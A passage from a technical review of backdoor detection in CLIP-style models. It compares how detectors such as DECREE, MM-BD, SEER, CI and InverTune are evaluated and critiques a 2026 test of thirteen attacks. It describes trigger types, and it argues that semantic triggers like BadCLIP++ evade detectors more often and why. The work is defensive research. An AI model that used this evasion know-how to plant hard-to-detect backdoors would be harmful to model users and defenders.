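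CI can find a backdoor's target without reproducing the attacker's trigger. It found the target in all ten Blended models, although the Blended trigger changes pixels by at least ten times CI's limit, and in eight of the ten WaNet models, although WaNet's trigger warps the image. It also found the target in an ImageNet model where the SIBA trigger worked only 20% of the time.

All three errors came from datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, on which the models were poor at telling unfamiliar classes apart. Jindal and colleagues argue that nobody would bother to put a backdoor in such a weak model. This argument is not very convincing, since a company may use the best model it can get for a difficult task, and the attacker only needs the trigger to work.

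The list of classes is a bigger limitation. Each scan covered at most 50 classes, and the team made sure the target was among them, so the test doesn't show what happens when the target is missing. Scanning 50 classes took just under an hour on an A100 graphics card, so 1,000 classes would take most of a day.

Jindal and colleagues also ran CI on three ordinary CLIP models with a Blended-style backdoor in the image encoder. CI flagged all three and identified their targets, which is encouraging, but three models are too few to estimate a detection rate. They say that CI is untested on semantic triggers and that nobody has demonstrated such attacks on CLIP. By "semantic triggers" they probably mean everyday objects, because they cite the BadCLIP attack by Liang and colleagues, whose patch is fitted to the target's text. They did not test CI on that attack either.

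### Using a recovered trigger to remove the backdoor

Jindal and colleagues also used the recovered perturbations to repair the models, by fine-tuning them on correctly labeled photographs that contained the perturbation. This cut the average attack success rate from 84% to 6%. A random perturbation only cut it to 53%, and one that CI had recovered for the wrong class cut it to 47%, so the right perturbation is clearly connected to the backdoor.

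*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, NDSS 2026), mentioned earlier with SEER, does the same for ordinary CLIP models. It identifies the target class by adding one universal perturbation to 50,000 photographs and checking which class gains the most. In a model with the BadCLIP backdoor of Liang and colleagues and the target "mushroom", the number of photographs classified as mushrooms rose from 6 to 48,623. InverTune then reconstructs a trigger for that class and fine-tunes the neurons that respond to it. On ImageNet, this reduced the attack success rate from 98.4% to 0.5% and the model's accuracy from 58.3% to 55.3%.

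InverTune can repair a model even when it is given a slightly wrong target class. When Sun and colleagues deliberately gave it the closely related class "agaric" instead of "mushroom", the attack success rate fell to 1%, but with "bee" it stayed at 79%.

InverTune always picks a target, even in a clean model, so it is not a detector, and the paper gives no detection rate. But the triggers it reconstructs might be usable for detection, because they succeeded between 76% and 91% of the time across six kinds of backdoor and less than 0.2% of the time on the one clean model tested. For BadCLIP's semantic trigger, which DECREE reportedly misses, the success rate was 90%, so at least in this case inversion could find a working trigger once it had a target.

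### What each detector needs

A defender who doesn't know where a backdoor might be would have to run several scans, and each one adds false alarms. For a prompt-tuned CLIP model, the scans could be DECREE for the image encoder, AMDET for the text encoder and CI for the small network. Their false positive rates are about 2%, 13% and 10%, so if their errors are independent, nearly a quarter of clean models would be flagged at least once.

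| Detector | Trigger assumed | Data needed | List of classes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | small patch, the same on every image | some unlabelled images | no | score and patch |
| MM-BD | no particular form | none | yes | p-value and target class |
| SEER | small pattern, the same on every image | unlabelled images (5,000 in the main test) | no | score, pattern and target word |
| TIJO | a word, an image pattern or both | a few images with questions, and models known to be clean or backdoored | yes (the possible answers) | loss, word, image features and target answer |
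| AMDET | fixed text, 1 to 15 tokens in the tests | 4,000 prompts and a trusted clean encoder | no | verdict, token vector and target embedding |
| CI | faint change to the whole image | 1,000 unlabelled images | yes | score, perturbation and target class |

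## What detection success rate and detection margin measure

The detection success rate (DSR) of a detector is the share of backdoored models that it flags, also called recall or the true positive rate. It is calculated without clean models, so a detector that flags every model has a DSR of 100%. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean models it flags, is also 100%. A looser threshold raises both rates, so a DSR means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

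The CIFAR-10 tests of Wang and colleagues include a real example. They ran ABS and PT-RED, a detector designed for faint patterns added to the image, and then tried flagging a model whenever either detector flagged it. Averaged over the ten attack settings, ABS found 67% of the backdoored models, PT-RED found 58% and the combination found 86%. But the combination also flagged a third of the clean models, compared with 7% for ABS and 23% for PT-RED. (Those two rates add up to only 30%, so at least one verdict presumably changed between runs.)

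### Three ways of counting a success

The papers on DECREE, MM-BD and SEER all report a percentage of successful detections, but they count different things.

Feng and colleagues report accuracy, the share of all models, clean and backdoored, that DECREE classifies correctly. For CLIP encoders with the target word "one", DECREE missed 3 of 12 backdoors and raised no false alarms, so its accuracy was 87.5% and its DSR was 75%. Among the smallest CIFAR-10 encoders, it flagged all 30 backdoored encoders and 2 of the 30 clean ones for each target, so its accuracy, 96.7%, was lower than its DSR of 100%. Accuracy also depends on the share of models with backdoors. Three quarters of the 444 encoders had them, so flagging every encoder would have given 75% accuracy.

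Wang and colleagues also use the term "detection accuracy" for MM-BD, but they count a backdoored model as detected only if the method also identifies the right target class. For SEER, Zhu and colleagues report a detection success rate (DSR) for the verdict and a separate text success rate for the target. SEER flagged 8 of the 10 BadEncoder models and recovered the target word in 7, so it would have scored at most 7 out of 10 under MM-BD's rule.

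| Figure | Detector | What counts as a success | Result for a program that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | DECREE | the right verdict on any model, clean or backdoored | 50% with equal numbers of each |
| Detection accuracy | MM-BD | a backdoored model flagged, with the right target class | about 10% if it guesses among ten classes |
| DSR | SEER | a backdoored model flagged | 100% |

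An advantage of MM-BD's rule is that a detector gets very little credit for flagging models indiscriminately. However, the rule is stricter than necessary for a defender who only wants to avoid backdoored models, whatever their target. It also cannot be applied to DECREE, which does not identify a target.

### How much ten models can show

In two of its five settings, SEER flagged eight of the ten backdoored models, a detection success rate (DSR) of 80%. That figure is a rough estimate, because a detector with a true DSR of 60% would flag at least eight of ten about one time in six.

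A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. If a detector flags a share p̂ of n models, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Models flagged | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11 to 60% |
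| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49 to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72 to 100% |
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 81 to 97% |

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), works badly with so few models. For 8 successes out of 10, its upper limit is 105%, and for 0 out of 10, its interval has zero width.

With only 10 models per attack, even a large difference in detection success rate (DSR) between two attacks can be due to chance. If a detector flags 3 of 10 models with one backdoor and 8 of 10 with another, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Estimating a DSR near 80% to within roughly ten percentage points would take about 60 models per attack.

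Wang and colleagues report values such as "100.0 ± 0.0". The second number is the standard deviation of the individual results, each scored as a success or a failure, and not a margin of error. It is zero whenever all the results agree, however few there are. For 30 successes out of 30, the standard deviation is zero, but the Wilson interval is 89 to 100%. For MM-BD's 4 false alarms on 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, the interval for the FPR is 5 to 30%.

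These intervals also assume that the tested models are drawn independently from the models a defender might encounter. The ten models in each of SEER's settings were much more alike than such a sample would be, so each interval reflects only chance variation among models of that kind. The uncertainty about a different attack or architecture is larger and cannot be calculated from these results.

### When backdoors are rare

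False alarms outnumbered true ones in the AMDET example, where one encoder in a hundred had a backdoor, and the effect grows as backdoors become rarer. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. A detector with a DSR of 92% and an FPR of 10% will flag about 9 of the 10, but also 999 of the 9,990 clean models. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is then real. If π is the share of models with backdoors, the general formula is

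$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\cdot \text{DSR}}{\pi\cdot \text{DSR}+(1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The scan is still useful because an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to 0.9%, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 11,000. The defender can spend her time on the 1,008 flagged models, but she shouldn't reject a model or accuse its publisher because of one alarm.

This problem doesn't show up in test collections because many of their models are backdoored. In Feng and colleagues' test, 330 of DECREE's 332 alarms were correct. With the same DSR and FPR, DECREE would raise about 10 true alarms and 180 false ones in the imaginary repository, so about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

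A detector with a DSR of 92% would need an FPR of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real. A test would need about 3,800 clean models and no false alarms to bring the upper end of the Wilson interval for the FPR below 0.1%. Feng and colleagues had 111 clean encoders, and Zhu and colleagues had 50 clean models.

### Where to set the threshold

A defender can lower the FPR by tightening the threshold, but this also lowers the DSR somewhat. If she has n clean models similar to the suspect, she can simply flag the suspect only if its score is more suspicious than all of theirs. A clean suspect is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of n + 1 models, so, ignoring ties, it is flagged with probability 1/(n + 1). The expected FPR is therefore about 9% with 10 clean models, 5% with 19, and 0.1% with 999.

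Wang and colleagues mention this kind of calibration but assume the defender has no clean models for the same task, because a defender who had one could just use it instead. MM-BD therefore takes its baseline from the other classes in the same model.

The way researchers choose thresholds can also favour one detector over another. Wang and colleagues kept MM-BD's p-value threshold at 0.05 but used whichever thresholds maximised the other detectors' performance, which makes MM-BD's lead in their tests more convincing. SEER's results, by contrast, benefit from a threshold chosen on the test models.

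### What the detection margin adds

A DSR counts narrow and clear verdicts equally. At a threshold of 3, SEER flags both a model with an index of 3.01 and one with an index of 4.8, but a slightly different threshold or another run of the search could reverse the first verdict. The detection margin (DM) is meant to capture some of this difference.

Liang and colleagues report DM alongside DSR in their 2026 test. They define it only in words, as "the score gap between clean and backdoored samples", and add that a smaller gap means a stealthier backdoor. Their paper contains no formula for DM and no account of how they normalised it, in either the main text or the appendices, and it names no code repository where a reader could look. It also leaves open whether a "sample" is a model or an image. Since DECREE, MM-BD and SEER each give one verdict per model, the natural reading is a difference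 between average scores:

$$\text{DM} = \big|\,\text{average score of backdoored models} - \text{average score of clean models}\,\big|$$

The clean models have a DM of zero for all three detectors, which fits a gap measured from the clean average. DM is reported as a percentage, and DECREE's values exceed 70%. If the underlying score is PL¹, a plain difference could hardly be that large, because it cannot exceed the clean encoder's score, and the clean encoders described earlier scored between about 0.11 and 0.30. Liang and colleagues may have divided the gap by the clean score. A fall from 0.147 to 0.044, as in the earlier CLIP example with a faint overlay, would then be a DM of 70%. This is a guess, and other normalisations could produce similar numbers.

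The appendix describes a lower area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure, as a sign of better detection. This is backwards, since a perfect detector scores 100%. The error is another reason to read the definition cautiously.

### Equal gaps with different overlap

Even with a clear formula, the gap between two averages leaves out how widely the scores vary around them. Take two invented detectors, each tested on the same five clean and five backdoored models, with higher scores being more suspicious:

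| | Scores of clean models | Scores of backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 |
| Detector B | 0.2, 1.2, 2.0, 3.2, 3.4 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.3, 5.7, 7.0 |

In both rows, the clean average is 2 and the backdoored average is 4, so the gap is 2. With a threshold of 3, detector A classifies every model correctly. Detector B misses two of the backdoored models and flags two of the clean ones, and no threshold separates the two groups.

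Similarly, in its main test, SEER missed two backdoors with the randomly placed patch, where the gap was widest (1.78 to 4.34), but found all ten with BadNets on ResNet-101, where the gap was much narrower (2.35 to 3.86).

Readers also cannot tell from the gap where the threshold lies. With a threshold of 3 and a gap of 1.1, the average backdoored model scores 0.1 above the threshold if the clean average is 2, and 0.7 above it if the clean average is 2.6. A reader needs the threshold and the individual scores as well as the gap to judge how secure a detector's classifications are.

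### Why gaps from different detectors do not compare

DECREE's PL¹ is a share of the image, MM-BD's margin statistic is a difference between logits, and SEER's anomaly index is a logarithm. Suspicious models have a lower PL¹ but higher values on the other two measures. The sizes of the gaps therefore can't be meaningfully compared across detectors.

The choice of unit can change a gap without affecting detection. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 100 makes every margin and the gap 100 times larger, but MM-BD's p-value stays the same because the fitted Gamma curve stretches by the same factor.

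Expressing each gap as a percentage of the clean score removes the unit, but the percentage still depends on the scale of the score. For SEER's ViT-B/16 models, the average index is 60% higher with a backdoor than without (4.2 against 2.63), but the underlying similarities differ by only 6%. SEER would classify the models the same way on either scale, as long as the threshold was converted too.

A DM can still be useful for comparing backdoors under one detector, with the same settings and clean models. Comparing DMs across detectors requires a common scale, and the most obvious one is the ordinary variation in each detector's scores.

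### Measures that take the spread into account

Dividing the gap by a standard deviation gives such a scale. If s_b and s_c are the standard deviations of the backdoored and clean scores, a common version is

$$d=\frac{\text{average backdoored score}-\text{average clean score}}{\sqrt{(s_b^2+s_c^2)/2}}$$

where the sign is reversed for scores like PL¹, so that a positive d always means the detector points the right way. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, a d of 1 means considerable overlap, and a d of 3 means very little. But with ten models, the standard deviation is itself uncertain: the true value could plausibly be a third smaller or 80% larger than the estimate. The measure also works poorly when a search succeeds on most models and fails completely on a few, as SEER seems to have done with the randomly placed patch.

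The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) depends only on the ranking of the scores. It compares every backdoored model with every clean one and counts how often the backdoored model looks more suspicious. If b_i and c_j are their scores, and there are n_b and n_c models,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_b n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_b}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\Big(\mathbf{1}[b_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[b_i=c_j]\Big)$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Taking a logarithm or changing the unit leaves the ranking as it was, so AUROC is comparable across detectors tested on the same models. But it assumes nothing about the threshold the defender will actually use. DECREE had an AUROC of 1.000 on CLIP encoders and still missed three backdoors at its fixed threshold of 0.1. AUROC also gives weight to thresholds with an FPR of 30% or 50%, which few defenders would accept.

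The true positive rate at a fixed FPR avoids that last problem. It is the DSR when the detector's threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of clean models. For a defender who scans thousands of models, this is probably the most informative single number, but measuring it requires many clean models. With only ten, the measured FPR can only be a multiple of 10%, so the test cannot measure the DSR at an FPR of 1%.

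| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between averages | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| DSR at a threshold of 3 | 100% | 60% |
| FPR at a threshold of 3 | 0% | 40% |
| Gap in standard deviations (d) | 12.6 | 1.1 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Highest DSR without a false alarm | 100% | 40% |

Liang and colleagues report AUROC for defences that screen single images. In another experiment, which uses a trigger as a watermark for recognising a model, they report the true positive rate at an FPR of 0.01%. Both experiments score images, which are easy to collect by the thousand. For the three model-level detectors, they report only DSR and DM. Feng and colleagues plotted the PL¹ of every encoder they tested, so readers can see the overlap. With ten clean and ten backdoored models, such a plot would need only twenty points per attack.

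## The 2026 test of three detectors on thirteen attacks

Most of the results so far come from papers that tested one detector on its own set of models, so it is hard to say whether a backdoor that escapes one detector would escape the others. In February 2026, Liang and colleagues ran DECREE, MM-BD and SEER on CLIP models with thirteen backdoors. The comparison takes up only one table and a paragraph in the paper that introduced their own attack, BadCLIP++, but it is the most direct evidence on whether semantic triggers are harder to find than fixed visual ones.

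Each model started as OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The team trained it further on 500,000 image-text pairs from Conceptual Captions, a dataset gathered from the web, and 1,500 of those pairs (0.3%) were poisoned. The target was always "banana". Clean CLIP was 59.7% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Twelve of the thirteen backdoored versions scored between 58.4% and 58.9%, and the VLTrojan version scored 54.6%.

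In the table, the attack success rate (ASR) is for zero-shot classification on ImageNet. Each detector's column gives the detection success rate (DSR) followed by the detection margin (DM), both in percent. DM values are comparable only within a column.

| Attack | Trigger in this test | ASR | DECREE | MM-BD | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | – | – | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| BadNets | patch of noise | 97.00 | 80 / 62.15 | 50 / 13.66 | 60 / 12.78 |
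| Blended | faint noise over the image | 99.62 | 100 / 71.51 | 50 / 18.21 | 90 / 33.10 |
| WaNet | slight warp | 98.37 | 50 / 40.20 | 50 / 15.62 | 70 / 23.45 |
| SIG | stripes | 89.48 | 40 / 21.33 | 60 / 27.73 | 80 / 27.47 |
| SSBA | invisible, different for each image | 50.28 | 20 / 13.18 | 40 / 10.35 | 30 / 9.25 |
| TrojVQA | small icon or logo | 98.25 | 40 / 21.47 | 40 / 14.99 | 20 / 3.55 |
| MABA | half-transparent symbol, such as a yellow dot | 33.49 | 70 / 47.59 | 50 / 15.62 | 50 / 16.24 |
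| VLTrojan | small highlighted graphic | 2.69 | 30 / 20.38 | 50 / 11.42 | 100 / 47.09 |
| BadEncoder | patch of noise | 88.97 | 20 / 15.54 | 50 / 21.20 | 90 / 30.43 |
| INACTIVE | weak learned pattern | 92.35 | 20 / 14.80 | 40 / 18.16 | 70 / 26.12 |
| mmPoison | texture placed on pictures of cats | 2.86 | 30 / 23.70 | 50 / 21.89 | 20 / 6.46 |
| BadCLIP | patch fitted to the target | 98.81 | 30 / 26.20 | 60 / 18.76 | 40 / 13.48 |
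| BadCLIP++ | patch like a QR code, fitted to the target | 99.99 | 10 / 9.43 | 30 / 9.71 | 20 / 2.40 |

No detector does well on every attack. DECREE flags every model backdoored with Blended but only one in ten backdoored with BadCLIP++. SEER's detection rate ranges from 20% to 100%, and MM-BD's never exceeds 60%. DECREE and SEER often disagree, even though their searches are similar. On BadEncoder, for example, DECREE flags 20% of the models and SEER flags 90%. Across the thirteen attacks, the correlation between their detection rates is only about 0.3.

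### Fixed visual triggers against the rest

The first five attacks in the table change only the image, using a pattern unrelated to bananas. The first two rows below show the average rates for these five attacks and for the other eight. The last two rows use narrower groups.

| Attacks | DECREE (DSR / DM) | MM-BD (DSR / DM) | SEER (DSR / DM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SIG and SSBA | 58 / 42 | 50 / 17 | 66 / 21 |
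| The other eight | 31 / 22 | 46 / 16 | 51 / 18 |
| BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SIG | 67.5 / 49 | 52.5 / 19 | 75 / 24 |
| BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ | 20 / 18 | 45 / 14 | 30 / 8 |

The gap between the first two rows is clear for DECREE, smaller for SEER and almost absent for MM-BD. However, these groups don't closely match the distinction between fixed visual and semantic triggers. SSBA fits the first group only loosely, because its pattern changes from image to image. The other eight attacks are a mixture. BadEncoder uses a patch of noise much like the BadNets one, TrojVQA uses an icon and MABA uses a yellow dot, and none of these triggers is related to bananas.

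BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ are the clearest cases of a trigger fitted to the target's meaning. Comparing them with the four attacks whose pattern is truly fixed widens the gap for all three detectors, to 47.5 percentage points for DECREE, 45 for SEER and 7.5 for MM-BD. This is the better comparison, but it includes only two semantic attacks, both designed by the same team.

The broader DECREE gap also depends heavily on BadNets and Blended. Without them, DECREE averages 37% on the rest of the first group (WaNet, SIG and SSBA), barely above its 31% on the other eight attacks. The table is therefore stronger evidence that DECREE is good at finding a noise patch and a noise overlay than that it is good at finding fixed visual triggers in general.

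Comparing BadNets with BadCLIP++ comes closer to a controlled comparison, because both use 16 × 16 pixel triggers placed at random positions. DECREE flags 80% of the BadNets models and 10% of the BadCLIP++ models, a difference that trigger size cannot explain. The attacks use different trigger patterns, but BadCLIP++ also changes the poisoned captions and the way the model is trained.

### How many models, and how different they were

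All 42 detection rates in the table, including those for clean models, are multiples of 10%. The simplest explanation is that each rate is based on ten results. With twenty results per rate, a figure such as 35% or 65% would almost certainly have appeared. Ten is an inference because Liang and colleagues do not state the number of models, either in the table or in their account of the detectors' settings.

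A test needs about 52 models per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 58% and 31% at the usual 5% significance level. Ten models per attack would give groups of 50 and 80, which looks like enough for DECREE only if the models are independent. Models with the same backdoor are likely to be near copies of one another, so ten more BadNets models would mainly add evidence about BadNets, with very little about other fixed triggers. The sample size for a claim about kinds of trigger is therefore the number of attacks, which is five in one group and eight in the other.

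A simple way to allow for this is to check how often an arbitrary split of the attacks would produce a gap at least as large. Thirteen attacks can be split into groups of five and eight in 1,287 ways. In 107 of these splits, or about 8%, DECREE's averages for the two groups differ by at least the observed amount, in either direction. For SEER the share is 39%. The DECREE gap is therefore suggestive, but the SEER gap could easily be due to which attacks the team happened to include.

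It is also unclear how many clean models Liang and colleagues tested. MM-BD and SEER each flag 10% of clean models, which requires at least ten results. But OpenAI published only one CLIP model with a plain ResNet-50, and the 59.7% accuracy that the paper gives for "clean" belongs to that pre-trained model. The team may have fine-tuned several clean copies or scanned the same model ten times from different random starting points. If it scanned one model repeatedly, the 10% rate would measure how repeatable the search is on that model, not how often the detectors flag other clean models.

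MM-BD's results may not be independent across attacks. Its thirteen rates for backdoored models all lie between 30% and 60%. If each rate came from ten independent models and MM-BD had a true rate of about 48% on every attack, chance alone would normally spread the rates about twice as widely. A spread this narrow would occur less than 1% of the time, and real differences between attacks would make it even rarer. Using the same ten random starts for every attack might produce this pattern. MM-BD's entries for WaNet and MABA are also identical, with a DSR of 50% and a DM of 15.62, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

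If the clean baseline was the untouched OpenAI model, it lacked the extra training on 500,000 captioned images that every backdoored model had received. A detector that reacted to this training would then seem to detect backdoors. MM-BD's results, around 50% for almost any attack and 10% for clean models, are what one would expect from such a detector. The table doesn't include the obvious control, a model trained on the same 500,000 pairs without the poison.

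SEER's detection rates of 20% for each of TrojVQA, mmPoison and BadCLIP++ are among the lowest, and it also flags 10% of clean models. Each rate is based on ten results, so the difference is two alarms against one, which is no evidence that SEER detected these backdoors.

### The authors' reading of the table

Liang and colleagues conclude that multimodal and semantic backdoors are much stealthier than traditional ones, and that BadCLIP++ is the hardest to detect. Their results support the claim about BadCLIP++, which has the lowest DM for all three detectors. No attack has a lower DSR, although TrojVQA and mmPoison tie with it under SEER.

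The second conclusion does not match the table. The paper's examples of stealthy backdoors are MABA, VLTrojan and INACTIVE, which it says have detection rates "generally below 50%" and margins between 10% and 30%. Of the nine detection rates in the table for these attacks, three are below 50%, three are exactly 50% and three are above it, and the average is 53%. SEER finds 100% of the VLTrojan models, its highest rate on any attack, and DECREE finds 70% of the MABA models, its third-highest. Those two entries also have margins of about 47, well above the stated range.

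The evidence that traditional backdoors are conspicuous is also selective. Liang and colleagues cite detection rates of 100% for Blended under DECREE and 70% for SIG under SEER. The table gives 80% for SIG, and the 70% is for WaNet, one row above. They do not mention that DECREE finds only 40% of the SIG models, or that SSBA is among the hardest attacks to detect in the comparison. SSBA, a 2021 attack that takes no account of the target's meaning, has an average detection rate of 30% across the three detectors, compared with 43% for BadCLIP, which is designed around that meaning. Only BadCLIP++ has a lower average, at 20%.

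### Backdoors that barely work

VLTrojan and mmPoison have attack success rates below 3%, but the detectors still flag many of the models backdoored with them. DECREE flags 30% of the models for each attack, MM-BD flags 50% for each, and SEER flags 100% of the VLTrojan models and 20% of the mmPoison models. Across all thirteen attacks, success rate and detection rate are almost uncorrelated, with coefficients of 0.14 for DECREE, −0.09 for MM-BD and 0.04 for SEER.

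The low success rate for mmPoison may be misleading. Liang and colleagues used pictures of cats as the source and "banana" as the target, and only a few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are cats. A backdoor that worked on every cat picture and nothing else would therefore have a very low success rate across ImageNet. It could still matter to a user with cat pictures, and DECREE and SEER would have trouble finding it because they look for a trigger that works on all images.

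This explanation doesn't apply to VLTrojan. It was designed for models that generate text about an image, and it seems to have transferred badly to CLIP. It also damaged the model more than any other attack, lowering accuracy by about five percentage points on ImageNet and about eight on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. SEER may be detecting that damage. The warning might still be useful to a defender, since the model is worse than it should be, but it probably shouldn't count as a detected backdoor.

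The two weak attacks do not account for the gap between the groups. Leaving them out changes the second group's averages only slightly, to 32% for DECREE, 45% for MM-BD and 48% for SEER. A stricter version keeps only attacks that succeed more than 88% of the time, which also removes SSBA and MABA:

| Attacks with an ASR above 88% | DECREE | MM-BD | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SIG | 67.5% | 52.5% | 75% |
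| TrojVQA, BadEncoder, INACTIVE, BadCLIP, BadCLIP++ | 24% | 44% | 48% |

The gaps widen for all three detectors when the weak backdoors are excluded, so the second group's lower rates are not simply due to failed attacks.

### Comparison with the detectors' own papers

Several of these attacks also appear in the original tests of the detectors. The table pairs the closest matches, using only the rate for each paper's own version of the attack.

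| Detector and attack | Original paper | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| DECREE, patch with a text target | 33 of 36 | 80% (BadNets) |
| DECREE, BadEncoder with an image target | 36 of 36 | 20% (BadEncoder) |
| MM-BD, WaNet | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| SEER, BadNets | 20 of 20 | 60% |
| SEER, Blended | 10 of 10 | 90% |
| SEER, BadEncoder | 8 of 10 | 90% |

Half of these pairs agree about as closely as samples of this size allow. DECREE's results on text-target patches are compatible, and so are SEER's on Blended and on BadEncoder.

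The results conflict most on how well DECREE detects BadEncoder. Feng and colleagues built their image-target backdoors with the BadEncoder team's released code, used the same ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and reported that DECREE found all 36. In the 2026 test, it found one in five. That difference is too large to be chance, but the backdoors were not the same. Feng and colleagues used a white square of 24 × 24 pixels in a fixed corner, while Liang and colleagues used a patch of random noise. Feng and colleagues also discarded any encoder whose backdoor worked less than 99% of the time in a classifier, and BadEncoder's success rate in the 2026 test was 89%.

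That selection rule affects what a detection rate means. Only Blended and BadCLIP++ have success rates above 99% in the 2026 test. DECREE detected all of the Blended models but only 10% of the BadCLIP++ models, so a high success rate did not guarantee detection.

SEER's drop on BadNets, from 20 of 20 to 6 of 10, is harder to dismiss as chance than its other differences. If the true rates were equal, a split this uneven would arise less than 1% of the time. However, Zhu and colleagues used different image encoders and target words.

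MM-BD averaged 48% in the 2026 test, far below what Wang and colleagues reported but above the 35% that Yu and colleagues measured. The drop from Wang and colleagues' result is unsurprising, because they tested ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers and the 2026 test used CLIP.

### Changes to the detectors

The detectors in this test also differ from the versions in their original papers. An appendix by Liang and colleagues gives the settings.

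| Detector | Original version | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| DECREE | flags an encoder if PL¹, the relative size of the recovered pattern, is below 0.1 | combines pattern size with the gain in similarity, and sets the threshold from clean models |
| MM-BD | compares the margins of all classes | limits the classes with a setting of 954, the number of "banana" |
| SEER | starts with a learning rate of 0.1 | uses a learning rate of 0.5 |

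The change to DECREE affects its verdicts. The appendix has no formula for the combined statistic, so readers can't work out whether a model with a given PL¹ would have been flagged. If the team set the threshold on the same clean models it then tested, the 0% false positive rate was close to guaranteed. The search also used batches of 32 images instead of 128.

The MM-BD setting is the most worrying. Liang and colleagues write that they restricted the scan with `class_slice=954` for efficiency. In ImageNet, which numbers its classes from 0, class 954 is "banana", the only class whose margin the backdoor is supposed to raise. If the setting keeps only the classes before 954, MM-BD never examined the target. If it keeps only class 954, MM-BD had no other classes to compare it with, and the testers gave MM-BD the target that a defender has to discover. If it keeps class 954 and everything after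 it, MM-BD scanned 46 classes, a far easier list than a real defender would have.

The appendix mentions deviations "across categories", which suggests that the scan was not limited to "banana", but it does not show which of the remaining readings is correct. If the scan left out "banana", its alarms must have had some other cause, such as the extra training. Either way, the MM-BD column is little evidence of how well MM-BD would work on CLIP with a full list of classes.

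SEER's threshold stayed at 3, which may not suit the higher learning rate. SEER raised one false alarm in ten clean results, compared with none in 50 in the original test. The threshold may be the reason, but the difference could also be chance.

The testers had an interest in the outcome because they were proposing BadCLIP++, and their table marks low detection rates and small margins as desirable. Nothing suggests that they weakened the detectors on purpose, but they had little reason to spend time tuning them. DECREE's 100% on Blended and SEER's 90% on Blended and BadEncoder show that both implementations could detect at least some backdoors. The table shows no comparable result for MM-BD, so a reader cannot tell whether it works poorly on CLIP or was set up badly.

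### Outside checks

No other team appears to have published a comparison of all three detectors on these attacks. The closest independent test is by Abdelraheem and colleagues, who used nearly the same poisoning setup (1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000 from Conceptual Captions) on transformer encoders. They took their DECREE code from the BadCLIP release.

DECREE detected all six of Abdelraheem and colleagues' models with a patch, an overlay or a warp. This detection rate is higher overall than the 80%, 100% and 50% in the 2026 test, but compatible with them. If those were the true rates, DECREE would still detect all six models, two per trigger, about 16% of the time. Abdelraheem and colleagues did not run MM-BD or SEER, and they did not scan their BadCLIP models, so their work cannot confirm the low rates for semantic triggers.

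Jindal and colleagues ran none of the three detectors on their prompt-tuned CLIP models, so their test provides no second measurement either.

Another test agrees with the DECREE results. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes ten backdoored CLIP models, each triggered by a different concept, such as a clock, a mirror or a cushion. DECREE flagged none of them. SSL-Cleanse, another detector for encoders trained without labels, flagged only the mirror model. These triggers are nameable objects rather than patches fitted to the target's text. The people who proposed the attack again ran the test themselves, and the published counts cover only backdoored models.

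Attack papers sometimes report that a detector succeeded. *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026) introduces a backdoor that becomes active when a user fine-tunes the model. The researchers adapted CLIP-Inspector to their setting and ran it on five backdoored CLIP models. It flagged all five, and the subsequent repair reduced the real trigger's success rate to 2.15%.

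## Why fixed visual triggers may stand out more than semantic ones

In the 2026 test, all three detectors flagged fewer of the BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ models than of the models whose trigger is a truly fixed pattern. One explanation comes from the original BadCLIP paper, which Liang and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2024.

### The shortcut explanation

A white square is unrelated to bananas, so before poisoning, the encoder places a street photograph with one on it near other street photographs and far from captions about bananas. Poisoning has to connect the square with those captions strongly enough to outweigh the rest of the image. Liang and colleagues call this connection a shortcut and argue that building it changes the encoder enough to be detected. If a patch's embedding already lies near captions about bananas, the encoder needs only a small adjustment, which leaves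 less for a detector to find. In the ideal case they describe, the unpoisoned model already outputs "banana" for the patch and needs no adjustment.

CLIP's training loss gives this idea some support. Let p be the probability that the model assigns to a poisoned image's own caption among all the captions in the batch, and let s be the similarity between that image and that caption. The image's share of the loss is −log p, and its slope is

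$$\frac{d(-\log p)}{ds} = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

If the model gives the banana caption a probability of 0.001 for an image with the white square, the loss pushes the image towards that caption with strength 0.999/τ. If the probability is already 0.9 with a semantic trigger, the push is 0.1/τ, about a tenth as strong. This calculation is inferred from the loss. The main BadCLIP paper argues from Bayes' rule and does not measure how far the weights move.

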